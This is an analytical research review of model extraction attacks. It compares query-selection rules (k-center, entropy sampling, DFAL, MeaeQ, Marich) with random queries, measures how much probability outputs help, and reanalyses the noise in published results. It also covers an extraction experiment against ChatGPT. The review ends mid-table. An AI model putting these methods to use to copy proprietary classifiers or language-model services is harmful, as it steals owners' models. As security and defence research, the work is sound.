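Rounding the probabilities restores some of the value of selecting queries. If the service rounds to two decimals, an answer of 1.00 shows only that the log-odds are above about 5.3. Queries far from the boundary then reveal little more than a label would, while queries near it still give a usable equation.

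### Why it might matter more

Probability outputs are much more informative for some inputs than for others. If the victim gives one class 99.9%, the output adds almost nothing to a top-1 label. The extra information is concentrated in inputs on which the victim is uncertain, which uncertainty sampling and DFAL try to select. If the victim and substitute are uncertain about the same photographs, these rules will collect more informative outputs than random sampling does. However, the victim may also be uncertain about irrelevant photographs.

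Probability outputs could also improve the selection itself. ActiveThief scores the pool with the substitute's own probability vectors, whatever the victim returns, so the victim's answers affect the choice of queries only through the substitute's training. A substitute trained on 1,000 probability outputs should give more useful scores in the second round than one trained on 1,000 labels.

The adaptive policy in Knockoff Nets depends more directly on the victim's answers because it computes its rewards from them. The table shows what remains of each score when the victim returns less information. Its entries follow from the formulas of Orekondy and colleagues and Pal and colleagues.

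| Score used for selection | Top-1 label | Top two scores | Full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, k-center, DFAL | Computed from the substitute | Computed from the substitute | Computed from the substitute |
| Certainty reward | Always 1 | Exact | Exact |
| Diversity reward | 1 minus the share of recent answers naming that class | Approximate | Exact |
| Loss reward | Depends only on the substitute's probability for the named class | Approximate | Exact |

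When the victim returns only top-1 labels, the certainty reward is constant, so the policy cannot learn from it. The diversity and loss rewards would still work in some form, but the largest saving in Knockoff Nets, 83% on the bird classifier, came from the certainty reward alone and so depended on a victim that returns scores.

### Ten thousand queries with probabilities

Pal and colleagues repeated their 10,000-query attacks on three image victims with probability outputs, using only the rule that had done best on each victim with top-1 labels. The table gives agreement in per cent and gains in percentage points. The rule names and gains come from matching these results with the top-1 results at the same budget.

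| Victim | Rule | Random, top-1 | Rule, top-1 | Rule, probabilities | Gain from the rule | Further gain from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | K-center | 91.64 | 95.80 | 98.61 | +4.16 | +2.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | K-center | 63.75 | 64.20 | 77.29 | +0.45 | +13.09 |
| GTSRB | DFAL | 67.72 | 72.71 | 86.90 | +4.99 | +14.19 |

On CIFAR-10, the probabilities added 29 times as many percentage points of agreement as the selection rule did, and on GTSRB nearly three times as many. MNIST is the exception, but the top-1 attack had already reached 95.8% agreement there, so the probabilities could add at most 4.2 points. They still removed two-thirds of the remaining disagreements.

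Access to probabilities improved extraction about as much as 20,000 extra queries. With probabilities, 10,000 queries did slightly better on MNIST and GTSRB than the best top-1 results at 30,000 queries, and about a percentage point worse on CIFAR-10. By interpolation, k-center with top-1 labels needs about 28,600 queries to match the 77.29% that 10,000 queries with probabilities reached on CIFAR-10, so the probabilities reduced the number of queries by 65%. In the top-1 experiments, k-center typically needed about 20% fewer queries than random sampling.

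A full comparison needs four results for each victim, and Pal and colleagues give three. The missing one is random sampling with probability outputs. The change in the value of selection is

$$\big(A_{\text{rule, prob}}-A_{\text{random, prob}}\big)-\big(A_{\text{rule, top-1}}-A_{\text{random, top-1}}\big),$$

where A is agreement. On GTSRB the second bracket is 4.99 points, and the first is 86.90 minus an unknown number. If random sampling with probabilities would have reached 82%, DFAL is worth as much as before. If it would have reached 87%, DFAL is worth nothing. The results for probabilities therefore do not count for or against selection, although they do show that an attacker on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB gains more from getting probabilities than from the best choice of queries.

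### Random queries and restricted answers

Some services return less than the full probability vector to make extraction harder. Orekondy and colleagues simulated this on the Caltech256 victim. The table gives the substitute's accuracy as a share of its accuracy when trained on full probabilities.

| What the victim returns | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Top-1 label | 76–84%, depending on the budget |
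| Two highest scores | 91% |
| Five highest scores | 96% |
| All scores, rounded to two decimals | 99% |

The second score alone recovers about half of the accuracy the substitute loses when the attacker sees only a top-1 label, probably because it identifies the neighbouring class and shows how close the boundary is. Rounding barely reduced accuracy, so the loss of information far from the boundary seems to matter little here. Orekondy and colleagues measured how these restrictions affect the substitute's accuracy, but not whether they change the gap between random and adaptive sampling.

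In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) re-ran the random version of Knockoff Nets on five victims, all pretrained ResNet-34 networks. The attacker also used a pretrained ResNet-34 and had 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each category. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Victim | Classes | Victim's accuracy | Substitute, probabilities | Substitute, top-1 label | Loss (points) |
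|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 | 74.6 | 68.5 | 41.9 | 26.6 |
| CUBS200 | 200 | 77.2 | 54.8 | 18.0 | 36.8 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 98.1 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6 | 71.1 | 53.6 | 17.5 |
| Diabetic5 | 5 | 71.1 | 59.3 | 54.7 | 4.6 |

Atli and colleagues attribute the size of the loss to the number of classes, because a label omits more information when there are more classes. The loss was largest for the two victims with at least 200 classes. Atli and colleagues describe it as low or zero for the other three, but it was 17.5 points for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, and less than one point for GTSRB, which has 43, so the number of classes is at best part of the explanation.

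The results in the probability column don't match the main replication in the same paper, where substitutes trained on probabilities reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and 70.9% on CUBS200, 16 to 17 points higher than in this comparison. Atli and colleagues do not explain the difference. If something other than the answers lowered these substitutes' accuracy, the measured losses from using top-1 labels may be wrong too. The Caltech256 substitute kept only 61% of its accuracy with top-1 labels, compared with 76% to 84% in Knockoff Nets, so both studies found that top-1 labels reduce accuracy, but by different amounts.

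Results on GTSRB also show that the value of probabilities depends on the set-up. Probabilities added 14 points for Pal and colleagues, who used 10,000 queries and a substitute trained from random weights, but less than a point for Atli and colleagues, who used up to ten times as many queries and a pretrained network.

Atli and colleagues' main replication on CIFAR-10 suggests that selection may still help when the victim returns probabilities. The victim classified few of the 100,000 ImageNet photographs as deer or horses. The substitute's accuracy was 79% on horses, against 96% for the victim, and 84% against 95% on deer. On automobiles, it was 95% against 97%. So even with 100,000 queries, probabilities did not fully make up for the classes that random sampling rarely covered. Atli and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add queries for the rare classes or drop those with low confidence,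 but they did not test this.

An owner can also distort the probabilities while leaving the top class unchanged. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* describes one such defence, which alters the victim's final layer. Pal and colleagues point out that it does not stop an attacker who uses only the label. Such an attacker is in the top-1 setting, where k-center added about two points. The adaptive policy is more vulnerable because a false second score corrupts its certainty reward, and discarding the scores would make that reward constant.

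Services differ in how much they return, so attackers cannot assume they will get either probabilities or a single label. *Army of Thieves* uses top-1 labels as the setting closest to real services, which it says often return only the predicted class. Atli and colleagues cite services that return more, including Clarifai, which gave its ten most likely labels, and Google Cloud Vision, which gave up to 20 out of more than 10,000.

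### When the attacker already has relevant inputs

Shafran and colleagues compared three attackers who used only images or sentences from the victim's training set. One received probabilities, one received top-1 labels, and one used the true labels without querying the victim. Their substitutes were almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10 and MNLI. With 30% of the training set, they also learned at about the same speed. Probabilities helped somewhat only when there was very little data, such as 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Results were similar on Caltech256, CUBS200 and Indoor67.

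Shafran and colleagues conclude that the victim serves mainly as a source of labels. The queries may have contributed to this result because they were the victim's own training images. A classifier is usually very confident about images it was trained on, so its probabilities for them are close to the true labels, and the three attackers were training on nearly the same answers. The victim might have returned more varied probabilities for new photographs of the same kind, which are what most attackers with in-distribution data would have.

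Probabilities mattered more when the attacker filled the 50,000-query budget with unrelated images. The table gives the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a percentage.

| In-distribution images | Filler | Top-1 labels | Probabilities | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | Random pixels | 26.43 | 47.24 | +20.8 |
| 500 (1%) | House numbers | 68.14 | 75.33 | +7.2 |
| 5,000 (10%) | Random pixels | 81.31 | 82.56 | +1.25 |

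Probability outputs helped more when the queries were worse. On MNLI, where the filler text is closer to the task data, the gains were even smaller.

In the table, replacing random pixels with house numbers raised accuracy by 41.7 points with top-1 labels and 28.1 with probabilities. Using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images instead of 500 raised it by 54.9 points with labels and 35.3 with probabilities. In both cases, the gain from better inputs was about a third smaller with probabilities. This suggests that the gains from a selection rule should also shrink, if the rule works by replacing poor queries with better ones.

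That inference is limited because replacing noise with photographs changes the queries far more than any selection rule does, and the attackers in these experiments sent all their inputs without selecting among them. The comparison also applies best to rules that find more relevant inputs, such as the adaptive policy. Uncertainty sampling may pick inputs for which the probabilities are especially informative, so its gains could grow when the classifier returns them.

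### Comparisons across attacks

Comparing published attacks does little to show whether probability outputs change the value of selection, because the attacks differ in more than the type of output they use. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* lists the active-learning attacks as using labels and Knockoff Nets as using logits, the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities. These attacks also differ in pretraining, the size of the pool and the need for a labelled pool. *Army of Thieves* reports that earlier attacks with full probability vectors did far better than those with top-1 labels, but those attacks also differed in other ways.

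With unrelated pools, the adaptive policy beat random sampling by 1.1 points on average when the target returned probabilities, and k-center in ActiveThief beat it by 1.8 points on images when the target returned only top-1 labels. The second gain is larger, as expected from the first argument, but the difference between the two is smaller than the noise in either set of experiments, and the selection rules are different.

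MExMI comes closer to a controlled test. It led ActiveThief by about 11 points both when the victim returned full probabilities and when the same victim returned only the score of its top class. But neither run included random sampling, and a top-class score still carries more information than a label alone.

A direct test would run random sampling and one selection rule on the same victim, each with labels and with probabilities, and repeat all four attacks many times. In the Marich experiments, accuracy with random queries and a pretrained substitute varied by about 2 points from run to run. The change in the value of selection is calculated from four such accuracies, so with one run of each attack its standard deviation would be about 4 points. Detecting a change of 2 points, as large as k-center's average gain on images in ActiveThief, would take about 16 runs of each attack.

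## Evidence from text classifiers

Most of the comparisons so far used image classifiers. The ActiveThief experiments on text, where selection gained about two points, used small convolutional substitutes and at least 10,000 queries. Later attacks on text start with a pretrained language model, which has already learned from a large body of unlabelled text, and train it briefly as a classifier, a step called fine-tuning. This approach needs far fewer queries, and the queries can be nonsensical.

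### Words cannot move by small steps

DFAL does not suit text, because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tried the nearest equivalent using HotFlip, an algorithm that swaps pieces of a text to make a classifier err. They reported limited success and gave no figures. Uncertainty sampling and k-center can be applied to text without changes.

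### Random words as queries

Krishna and colleagues attacked victims built on BERT-large, a publicly available language model, and fine-tuned the same model to make the substitute. One victim classified film-review sentences from SST-2. Another labeled sentence pairs from MNLI as "entailment" (one follows from the other), "contradiction" or "neutral". The victims returned probabilities.

The attackers used two kinds of query and no selection rule. Some queries were strings of words drawn at random from the 10,000 most common words in Wikipedia. Others were real Wikipedia sentences with the rarer words replaced by random common ones. The table gives the substitute's accuracy in per cent. Query budgets are multiples of the size of the victim's training set, which has 67,349 examples for SST-2 and 392,702 for MNLI.

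| Victim (its accuracy) | Queries | 0.1× | 0.2× | 0.5× | 1× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (93.1) | Random words | 75.9 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| | Wikipedia | 89.6 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| MNLI (85.8) | Random words | 59.1 | 70.6 | 75.7 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| | Wikipedia | 68.0 | 71.6 | 75.9 | 77.8 | 79.3 |

With one query per training example, random-word queries came within 1.5 points of Wikipedia sentences on both tasks. On images, by contrast, uniform noise was nearly useless against the deep victim models in the ActiveThief experiments. The advantage of real sentences over random words is largest at small budgets, where it reached 14 points on SST-2.

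The SST-2 results also leave little room for a selection rule to improve extraction at these budgets. An attacker with 6,735 Wikipedia queries reached 89.6%, and a hundred times as many queries added less than two percentage points. Any large reduction in queries has to come at budgets of a few thousand or fewer.

On MNLI, the substitute's accuracy depended heavily on how the attackers built each pair of sentences. Pairing two unrelated Wikipedia sentences gave 52.0% accuracy, because the victim almost always predicted "neutral" or "contradiction". Pairing a sentence with a shuffled copy of itself gave 56.1%, because the victim mostly predicted "entailment". When the attackers copied a sentence and replaced three of its words, the victim's predictions were more evenly spread and accuracy rose to 76.0%. This gain of 20 to 24 points came from a more balanced mix of labels, which k-center selection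 is also meant to produce by finding missing classes.

### What pretraining supplies

Krishna and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining on a question-answering model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The model answers by selecting a span of the passage, so it is not a classifier. They scored it using F1, which measures how much the words in its answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

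A BERT-large model trained on the original data scored 90.6, and a BERT-large substitute trained on Wikipedia queries scored 86.1, a loss of 4.5 points. The same attack worked less well with QANet, a smaller network that started from random weights apart from pretrained word vectors. QANet scored 79.5 when trained on the original questions with the victim's answers, but 58.9 with Wikipedia queries. This loss of 20.6 points was over four times as large. BERT-large has already learned enough about language in pretraining to learn the task from odd queries, while QANet has to learn the language from the queries as well.

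The attacker's choice of model also mattered more than whether it matched the victim's. When the MNLI victim was built on the smaller BERT-base, a BERT-large substitute reached 76.3% accuracy and a BERT-base substitute reached 75.7%.

Giving these attackers top-1 labels instead of probabilities lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on MNLI. Probabilities helped much more in the ActiveThief attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which used far fewer queries.

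### Queries on which several victims agree

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether some meaningless queries are better than others. They trained five SQuAD victims that differed only in random seed and compared their answers. The average F1 between pairs of victims was 90.4 on ordinary test questions, 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random-word queries. The victims were equally good at the task, but their answers to meaningless queries depended heavily on the seed.

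They then ranked a large pool of queries by how well the five victims agreed and trained substitutes on the top and bottom of the ranking. Substitutes trained on high-agreement queries consistently beat those trained on the same number of random or low-agreement queries. The gap between high and low agreement was widest for small sets. The test covered only question answering, so it is not direct evidence about sentiment or topic classifiers, though the reasoning could apply to them.

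This is consistent with uncertainty sampling because that method measures the substitute's uncertainty, while the other measures disagreement among victims. Suppose a substitute for a sentiment classifier gives 50% to each class for two texts, so entropy ranks them equally. The first is an understated compliment, which all five victims would label favourable. Its label teaches the substitute something that every victim learned from the training data. The second is a line from a railway timetable, which three victims would label favourable and two unfavourable. Only four of the ten possible pairs of victims agree on it, so its label mostly reflects the victim's random seed.

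A given victim model always produces the same output for the timetable, so an attacker whose goal is reconnaissance might still want to copy that output. But copying it is unlikely to help much on the victim's real test inputs, where victim models with different random seeds mostly agree.

The ideal query would therefore be one on which the substitute is unsure but the victims all agree. An attacker cannot find such queries directly, because training several victims requires the victim's training data. Krishna and colleagues suggested measuring agreement among extracted models instead and using it in an active-learning rule, but they did not test this. *Army of Thieves* uses almost the opposite rule, since its voting score favours images on which five substitutes disagree. Substitutes may disagree because they haven't yet learned something the victim has learned, or because the input has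 no sensible answer, and the score does not distinguish between these cases.

High agreement among victim models does not mean that a query makes sense to people. When three annotators answered queries on which all five victim models agreed, their answers exactly matched the models' answer 23% of the time for Wikipedia queries and 22% of the time for random words. On original SQuAD questions, the annotators gave the correct answer 77% of the time.

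### Uncertainty sampling with a few hundred queries

*MeaeQ* (Dai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) compares entropy sampling with random sampling at small query budgets, where selection can help. The four victim models are BERT-base classifiers that detect hate speech, classify film reviews by sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and sort news by topic (AG News). They return top-1 labels. The substitutes are also BERT-base, and the queries are chosen from Wikipedia text.

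"MeaeQ: Mount Model Extraction Attacks with Efficient Queries" tests two forms of random sampling. The attacker either draws all the queries at once or draws them over several rounds, as in active learning, but still at random. The paper's own method, MeaeQ, chooses queries without a substitute model. A language model trained on MNLI scores whether each Wikipedia sentence fits a description such as "This is a movie review", and the attacker discards sentences that score below 95%. The attacker then groups the remaining sentences into as many clusters as the budget allows and queries the sentence nearest the centre of each cluster.

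The table gives average agreement over ten runs, in per cent.

| Victim | Queries | Random, one round | Random, several rounds | Entropy | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2 | 44.3 | 53.2 | 75.8 |
| | 382 | 45.1 | 46.0 | 67.1 | 79.1 |
| | 574 | 47.7 | 51.0 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| SST-2 | 201 | 67.8 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| | 335 | 76.6 | 81.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| | 536 | 78.6 | 84.0 | 82.8 | 86.5 |
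| IMDB | 120 | 53.4 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 65.3 |
| | 200 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
| | 320 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 72.6 | 79.9 |
| AG News | 360 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| | 600 | 74.0 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 84.5 |
| | 960 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 85.3 |

Entropy sampling beat one-round random sampling in all 12 comparisons, by 8.3 points on average. Most of that average gain came from hate speech detection. Few Wikipedia sentences resemble hate speech, and Dai and colleagues found that random queries could produce as many as 30 examples of one class for each example of the other. At that ratio, 191 queries include about six from the rarer class. The one-round substitute had exactly 50% accuracy on a two-class test, which suggests that it gave every text the same label. With 574 queries, entropy sampling found enough examples to reach 78.7% agreement. Selection probably helped most here because random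 queries nearly missed a class, as with Fashion-MNIST in the ActiveThief experiments.

On the other three victims, entropy sampling beat one-round random sampling by 4.2 points on average, but beat multi-round random sampling by only 1.4. So about two-thirds of the apparent gain came from querying in rounds, not from selecting queries by entropy. Both random methods draw from the same pool, so the difference between them presumably comes from how the substitute trains, though Dai and colleagues do not explain it. Agreement typically varied by 3 to 8 points between runs, so gaps under about five points could be chance.

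Whether entropy sampling saves queries depends on which random baseline it is compared with. On SST-2, entropy sampling reached 78.5% with 335 queries. By interpolation, one-round random sampling needs about 526 queries to match that, so entropy sampling saved 36%. Random sampling over several rounds needs about 281, so entropy sampling used 19% more queries than that.

MeaeQ beat entropy sampling in every comparison, by 7.6 points on average. On SST-2, removing the relevance filter lowered agreement at every budget, while removing the clustering mattered less as the budget grew. The gain therefore comes largely from selecting text in a general pool that is closer to the victim's task, and the attacker needs only a public description of the service to apply this filter.

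Dai and colleagues also varied the query pool in the IMDB attack, sampling at random from each pool. With 320 queries, agreement was 63.2% for Wikipedia text, 76.5% for SST-2 training sentences, and 84.7% for IMDB training reviews. Replacing Wikipedia text with IMDB reviews added 21.5 points, while choosing Wikipedia queries by entropy added 9.4 and MeaeQ added 16.7. This is consistent with Shafran and colleagues' MNLI results, where the source of the queries also made a large difference.

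Random words, the other kind of query Krishna and colleagues used, did not work well in these experiments, probably because the attackers had fewer than 1,000 queries. On SST-2, random words were 14 points behind Wikipedia even with 6,735 queries.

Dai and colleagues also used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) as a victim, instructing it to label texts as hate speech or not. With about 1,531 queries and RoBERTa-large, another pretrained language model, as the substitute, agreement was 59.8% for one-round random sampling, 76.6% for entropy and 85.4% for MeaeQ. With GPT-2 small as the substitute, entropy reached 43.9%, about the same as random sampling (43.7%), while MeaeQ reached 79.5%. These figures are the best of ten runs rather than averages, which favours methods whose results vary widely.

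### Marich on news articles

Karmakar and Basu tested Marich on one text classifier, a BERT model that sorts BBC News articles by topic with 98.65% accuracy. They queried it with text from AG News and received top-1 labels. Both datasets contain news, so the query pool was much closer to the victim's task than Wikipedia is to film reviews. Dai and colleagues object that an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's training data could not count on having such a pool.

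The table gives the substitute's accuracy with 474 queries, in per cent, with standard deviations.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Marich | 85.5 ± 6.0 |
| Entropy | 79.3 ± 12.7 |
| Least confidence | 78.7 ± 7.2 |
| Random | 76.3 ± 16.8 |
| Margin | 72.8 ± 11.6 |
| K-center | 70.5 ± 15.9 |

Marich's lead over random sampling is 9.1 points, or about 1.6 standard errors over ten runs, so chance could account for it. Entropy's lead of 2.9 points is less than half a standard error, and k-center did worse than random sampling. Random sampling's results varied almost three times as much as Marich's, which may matter more to an attacker, who runs the attack once and would want to avoid an unlucky result.

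The paper's summary table gives different figures for the same victim and pool, with 87.0% for Marich and 76.4% for the best competitor at 1,070 queries. Karmakar and Basu do not reconcile the two sets.

### A service with a daily limit

In *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018) attacked Datumbox, a real service that classified texts as subjective or objective and allowed 1,000 free calls a day. They used tweets as queries. Their substitute was a small network without pretraining that took counts of common words in each tweet as input.

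The attacker trained a substitute on 100 labelled tweets, then scored 500, 1,000 or 2,000 new tweets and queried those whose scores were close to the border between the two classes. These came to 224, 579 and 1,007 tweets, about half of each batch. The comparison attack added the same number of random tweets.

Shi and colleagues report error rates for each class, from which agreement on their 100 test tweets can be calculated. As the number of queries grew, agreement was 72%, 76% and 81% with selection, and 69%, 70% and 69% with random sampling. The gaps are 3, 6 and 12 tweets, and the largest is only about two standard errors.

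The random baseline also looks too weak. Adding 1,007 random tweets to the first 100 raised agreement from 67% to 69%, but in a separate experiment 5,000 random tweets and a larger network gave about 87%. Shi and colleagues also chose the network's settings using the test tweets. A 12-point gain is surprising for a mild form of uncertainty sampling, in which a substitute that was wrong a third of the time selected half of each batch. Even when queries are free, an attacker would want to save them, because 5,000 labels take five days to collect and 1,107 take two.

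### Work from 2025 and 2026

A limited search found no extraction study from 2025 or 2026 that compares selection rules for copying text classifiers built on language models. The closest match, *LLM on a Budget* (Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025), uses the same procedure for a legitimate purpose. It trains small text classifiers on labels from a large language model, to avoid paying for the large model to label every document. The paper reports that its method needed up to 80% fewer labels than random sampling.

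The M-RARU rule picks a text at random and accepts it with a probability that rises with the small model's uncertainty. It therefore accepts some texts that the model classifies confidently, which makes it less likely to query near-duplicates from one region of high uncertainty. It also avoids scoring the whole pool before each choice. As printed, however, the main algorithm requests labels only after it has finished selecting, so the small model's uncertainty would be measured before it had trained on any of them. The experiments probably used the repeated rounds described in the accompanying text.

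The 80% is a best case from a favourable setting. Luccioli and colleagues choose their queries from the same collection of documents they want to classify, so their pool is in-distribution. An attacker with only Wikipedia text would also have to deal with irrelevant inputs.

Recent extraction research has also moved from classifiers to language models that generate text. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six attacks on these models, all with the same query budget. The attacks that use a fixed pool all send the same queries from it, so the benchmark compares ways of training on the answers but not ways of choosing queries from the pool.

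## Whether the savings replicate

Pal and colleagues reported one agreement figure for each combination of victim model, selection rule and query budget, so readers cannot see directly how much a figure would vary between runs of the same attack. The published figures still give some indication, and a few other researchers have since tested the same rules on their own victim models.

### Noise in the ActiveThief tables

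On IMDB, random sampling reached 78.79% agreement with 15,000 queries, 74.70% with 20,000, 80.71% with 25,000 and 79.23% with 30,000. More queries should not make a substitute worse, so the 4.1-point fall between 15,000 and 20,000 queries probably reflects an unlucky draw or a bad training run. The fall is larger than 82 of the 90 differences between a selection rule and random sampling in Pal and colleagues' main results. Sampling error from the test set is too small to explain it, because with 25,000 test reviews the standard error of one agreement figure is about 0.26 points.

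K-center's results on the same victim are strangely smooth, staying within 0.05 points of a straight line from 77.67% to 82.90%. If random sampling had scored 79.75% with 20,000 queries, halfway between its scores at the neighbouring query budgets, k-center's lead there would have been 0.5 points instead of 5.5, and k-center's average gain on IMDB would have been 2.2 points instead of 3.3.

Across the six victims, agreement fell in 10 of the 96 steps from one budget to the next, and the only falls larger than 0.7 points were on IMDB, the worst case. But where agreement is rising quickly, a bad run can still score higher than the run at the previous budget, so counting falls misses much of the noise.

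The spread of a rule's gain across the five budgets is a better guide to the noise, because if the true gain were the same at every budget, the five figures would differ only by chance. The table, calculated from the published figures, applies this to k-center. With only five budgets, the average gain should be at least 2.8 times its standard error for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

| Victim | Average gain (points) | Standard deviation across budgets | Standard error of the average | Gain divided by standard error |
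|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.22 | 1.64 | 0.74 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| GTSRB | 3.27 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 9.7 |
| MR | 2.08 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 4.9 |
| IMDB | 3.25 | 2.65 | 1.19 | 2.7 |
| AG News | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 2.2 |

Only GTSRB and MR pass, although IMDB comes close. The test is a little too strict for MNIST, where k-center gained 4.2 points at the smallest budget and about half a point at the others. This could be a real advantage over random sampling that shrinks as the budget grows.

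Other figures in the paper give mixed evidence about the size of the noise. When Pal and colleagues doubled the number of rounds, agreement changed by 0.03 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on GTSRB. The two versions sent different queries, so these small changes suggest that the noise on these victims is small. But the paper's two sets of full-pool figures differ by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10. A difference in pool size might explain that gap, but the set with the higher CIFAR-10 figure has the lower MNIST figure (98.54% against 98.81%). Chance or some other difference in training must have contributed to at least one of these gaps.

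A small error in agreement produces a large error in query savings. On CIFAR-10, agreement under random sampling rose by 0.3 points per thousand queries between 25,000 and 30,000 queries. K-center's gain on that victim has a standard deviation of 1.06 points, equivalent to about 3,600 queries at that rate. A rule no better than random sampling could easily appear to save 12% of its queries at a budget of 25,000, which is more than half of k-center's typical saving of about 20%.

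Choosing the best rule after seeing the results adds a further bias. Suppose four rules are equally good and each result varies by one point from run to run. The best of the four will score about one point above their common average by luck. An attacker who adopted that rule would lose this advantage on the next victim.

### Random sampling never came first

The best evidence against pure noise is that random sampling did not have the highest agreement in any of the 30 combinations of victim and budget. If all five image methods were equally good and every combination were independent, the chance of this happening in the 15 image experiments would be

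$$\left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^{15}\approx 3.5\%.$$

For text, with two selection rules and random sampling, the chance in 15 experiments is

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{15}\approx 0.2\%.$$

The experiments are not independent, however, because the five budgets for each victim use the same pool and test set. If k-center happens to suit one traffic-sign classifier, it will probably do well on it at every budget. In the extreme case, where the five results for a victim always rise and fall together, there are only three independent observations each for images and text. The chances are then $(4/5)^3$, or 51%, for images and $(2/3)^3$, or 30%, for text. The true values lie between these and the ones above.

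All 30 comparisons also used the same training procedure, so any disadvantage it gave random sampling would affect every one. Pal and colleagues ran the selection rules over ten rounds but drew the random queries all at once and trained on them once. They retrained the substitute from scratch in every round, so the extra rounds should not have given the selection rules a head start. But when Dai and colleagues drew random queries over several rounds in their text attacks, agreement on three of their four victims was almost three points higher on average than with a single round. A similar effect in ActiveThief would be larger than k-center's average gain.

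A safer calculation counts each victim once. K-center's average gain was positive on all six victims, which would happen one time in 64 if the gain were equally likely to be positive or negative. The mean of the six averages is 2.0 points, with a standard error of 0.4. K-center therefore probably produced better substitutes than random sampling in this set-up. The calculation doesn't show whether the advantage came from the queries or the training procedure, and it gives little information about the saving on any one victim.

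### A re-run with in-distribution pools

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* offers a useful check because its experimenters were testing a defence and had no selection rule of their own to promote. The defence makes users solve a computing puzzle before they can read an answer, with harder puzzles for users whose queries reveal more about the victim. The experimenters tested it against a set of extraction attacks, including four that use selection rules from the earlier preprint by Pal and colleagues: entropy, margin, greedy k-center and DeepFool.

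The victims classify MNIST (99.4% accuracy), Fashion-MNIST (92.2%), SVHN (96.2%) and CIFAR-10 (95.6%). The queries came from in-distribution pools that the victims had not trained on, and the victims returned labels. The entropy attack sent 1,000 queries per round, up to a total of 10,000 for MNIST, 25,000 for SVHN and 9,000 for CIFAR-10. The paper shows accuracy only as curves, so it is impossible to calculate the saving reliably.

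The results were mixed. The margin rule reached higher accuracy with fewer queries than entropy. On Fashion-MNIST, random queries could give a more accurate substitute than the simple selection rules. This agrees with Shukla's experiments, in which k-center's large gain on this dataset nearly disappeared when the query pool was in-distribution.

With this set-up, any saving could appear only at small budgets. The CIFAR-10 queries came from the dataset's 10,000 test images, some of which the experimenters kept for measuring accuracy. By 9,000 queries, every selection rule would have chosen nearly the whole pool, so the curves had to meet.

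The training schedule may also have favoured the selection rules. The experimenters sent all the random queries at once and then trained the substitute, but in the selection attacks they trained it after every round. For MNIST, each training stage lasted 50 passes over the queries collected so far. If the substitute kept its weights between rounds, then over ten rounds of 1,000 queries it would have processed 2.75 million images, against 500,000 for random sampling. Random sampling's good result on Fashion-MNIST is more impressive if its substitute received so much less training.

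The same paper reports that adding selection to MixMatch, as Jagielski and colleagues had suggested, had a "negligible effect" on accuracy, but it gives no figures for this effect and no details of the selection rules. MixMatch had only as many unlabelled images as queried ones, far fewer than in Jagielski and colleagues' attack. Even so, it reached 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8,000 random queries, while ordinary training on 9,000 queries reached 65.7%.

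An attack that reversed entropy sampling gives a rough idea of how much the choice of queries can matter. It chose the inputs with the lowest entropy to limit the burden the defence placed on its queries. The table compares its accuracy with that of Copycat CNN, which sends random queries and trains on the labels. The query pools were out-of-distribution.

| Victim | Pool | Queries | Random (Copycat CNN) | Lowest entropy | Difference (points) |
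|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ImageNet | 10,000 | 93.2% | 91.0% | −2.2 |
| SVHN | ImageNet | 25,000 | 87.6% | 86.3% | −1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 30,000 | 75.0% | 70.9% | −4.1 |

Choosing the inputs expected to teach the substitute least lowered its score by one to four points, which is similar in size to the gains from selecting informative inputs in ActiveThief. The comparison is loose, since the two attacks may differ in more than their queries. The random-sampling result for CIFAR-10 is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 78.1% for what appears to be the same attack with the same pool and budget. A three-point gap between two runs of random sampling would be larger than most of the gains under dispute.

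The adaptive policy from Knockoff Nets did much worse when rebuilt for this paper, reaching 43.9% accuracy on SVHN where random sampling reached 92.5%.

### Five rules against fifteen victims

Schmidl's master's thesis is the closest re-run of ActiveThief. He tested the same five rules with top-1 labels, at smaller budgets of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 queries. His fifteen victims cover five architectures on each dataset, whereas Pal and colleagues used one victim per dataset in their main experiments. He always used VGG16, a standard image network with 14.7 million parameters, as the substitute.

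Random sampling had the lowest agreement in all 45 combinations of victim and budget. The table shows its average agreement across the five victims and the other rules' average gains over it in percentage points, all calculated from the figures in the thesis.

| Dataset | Rule | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
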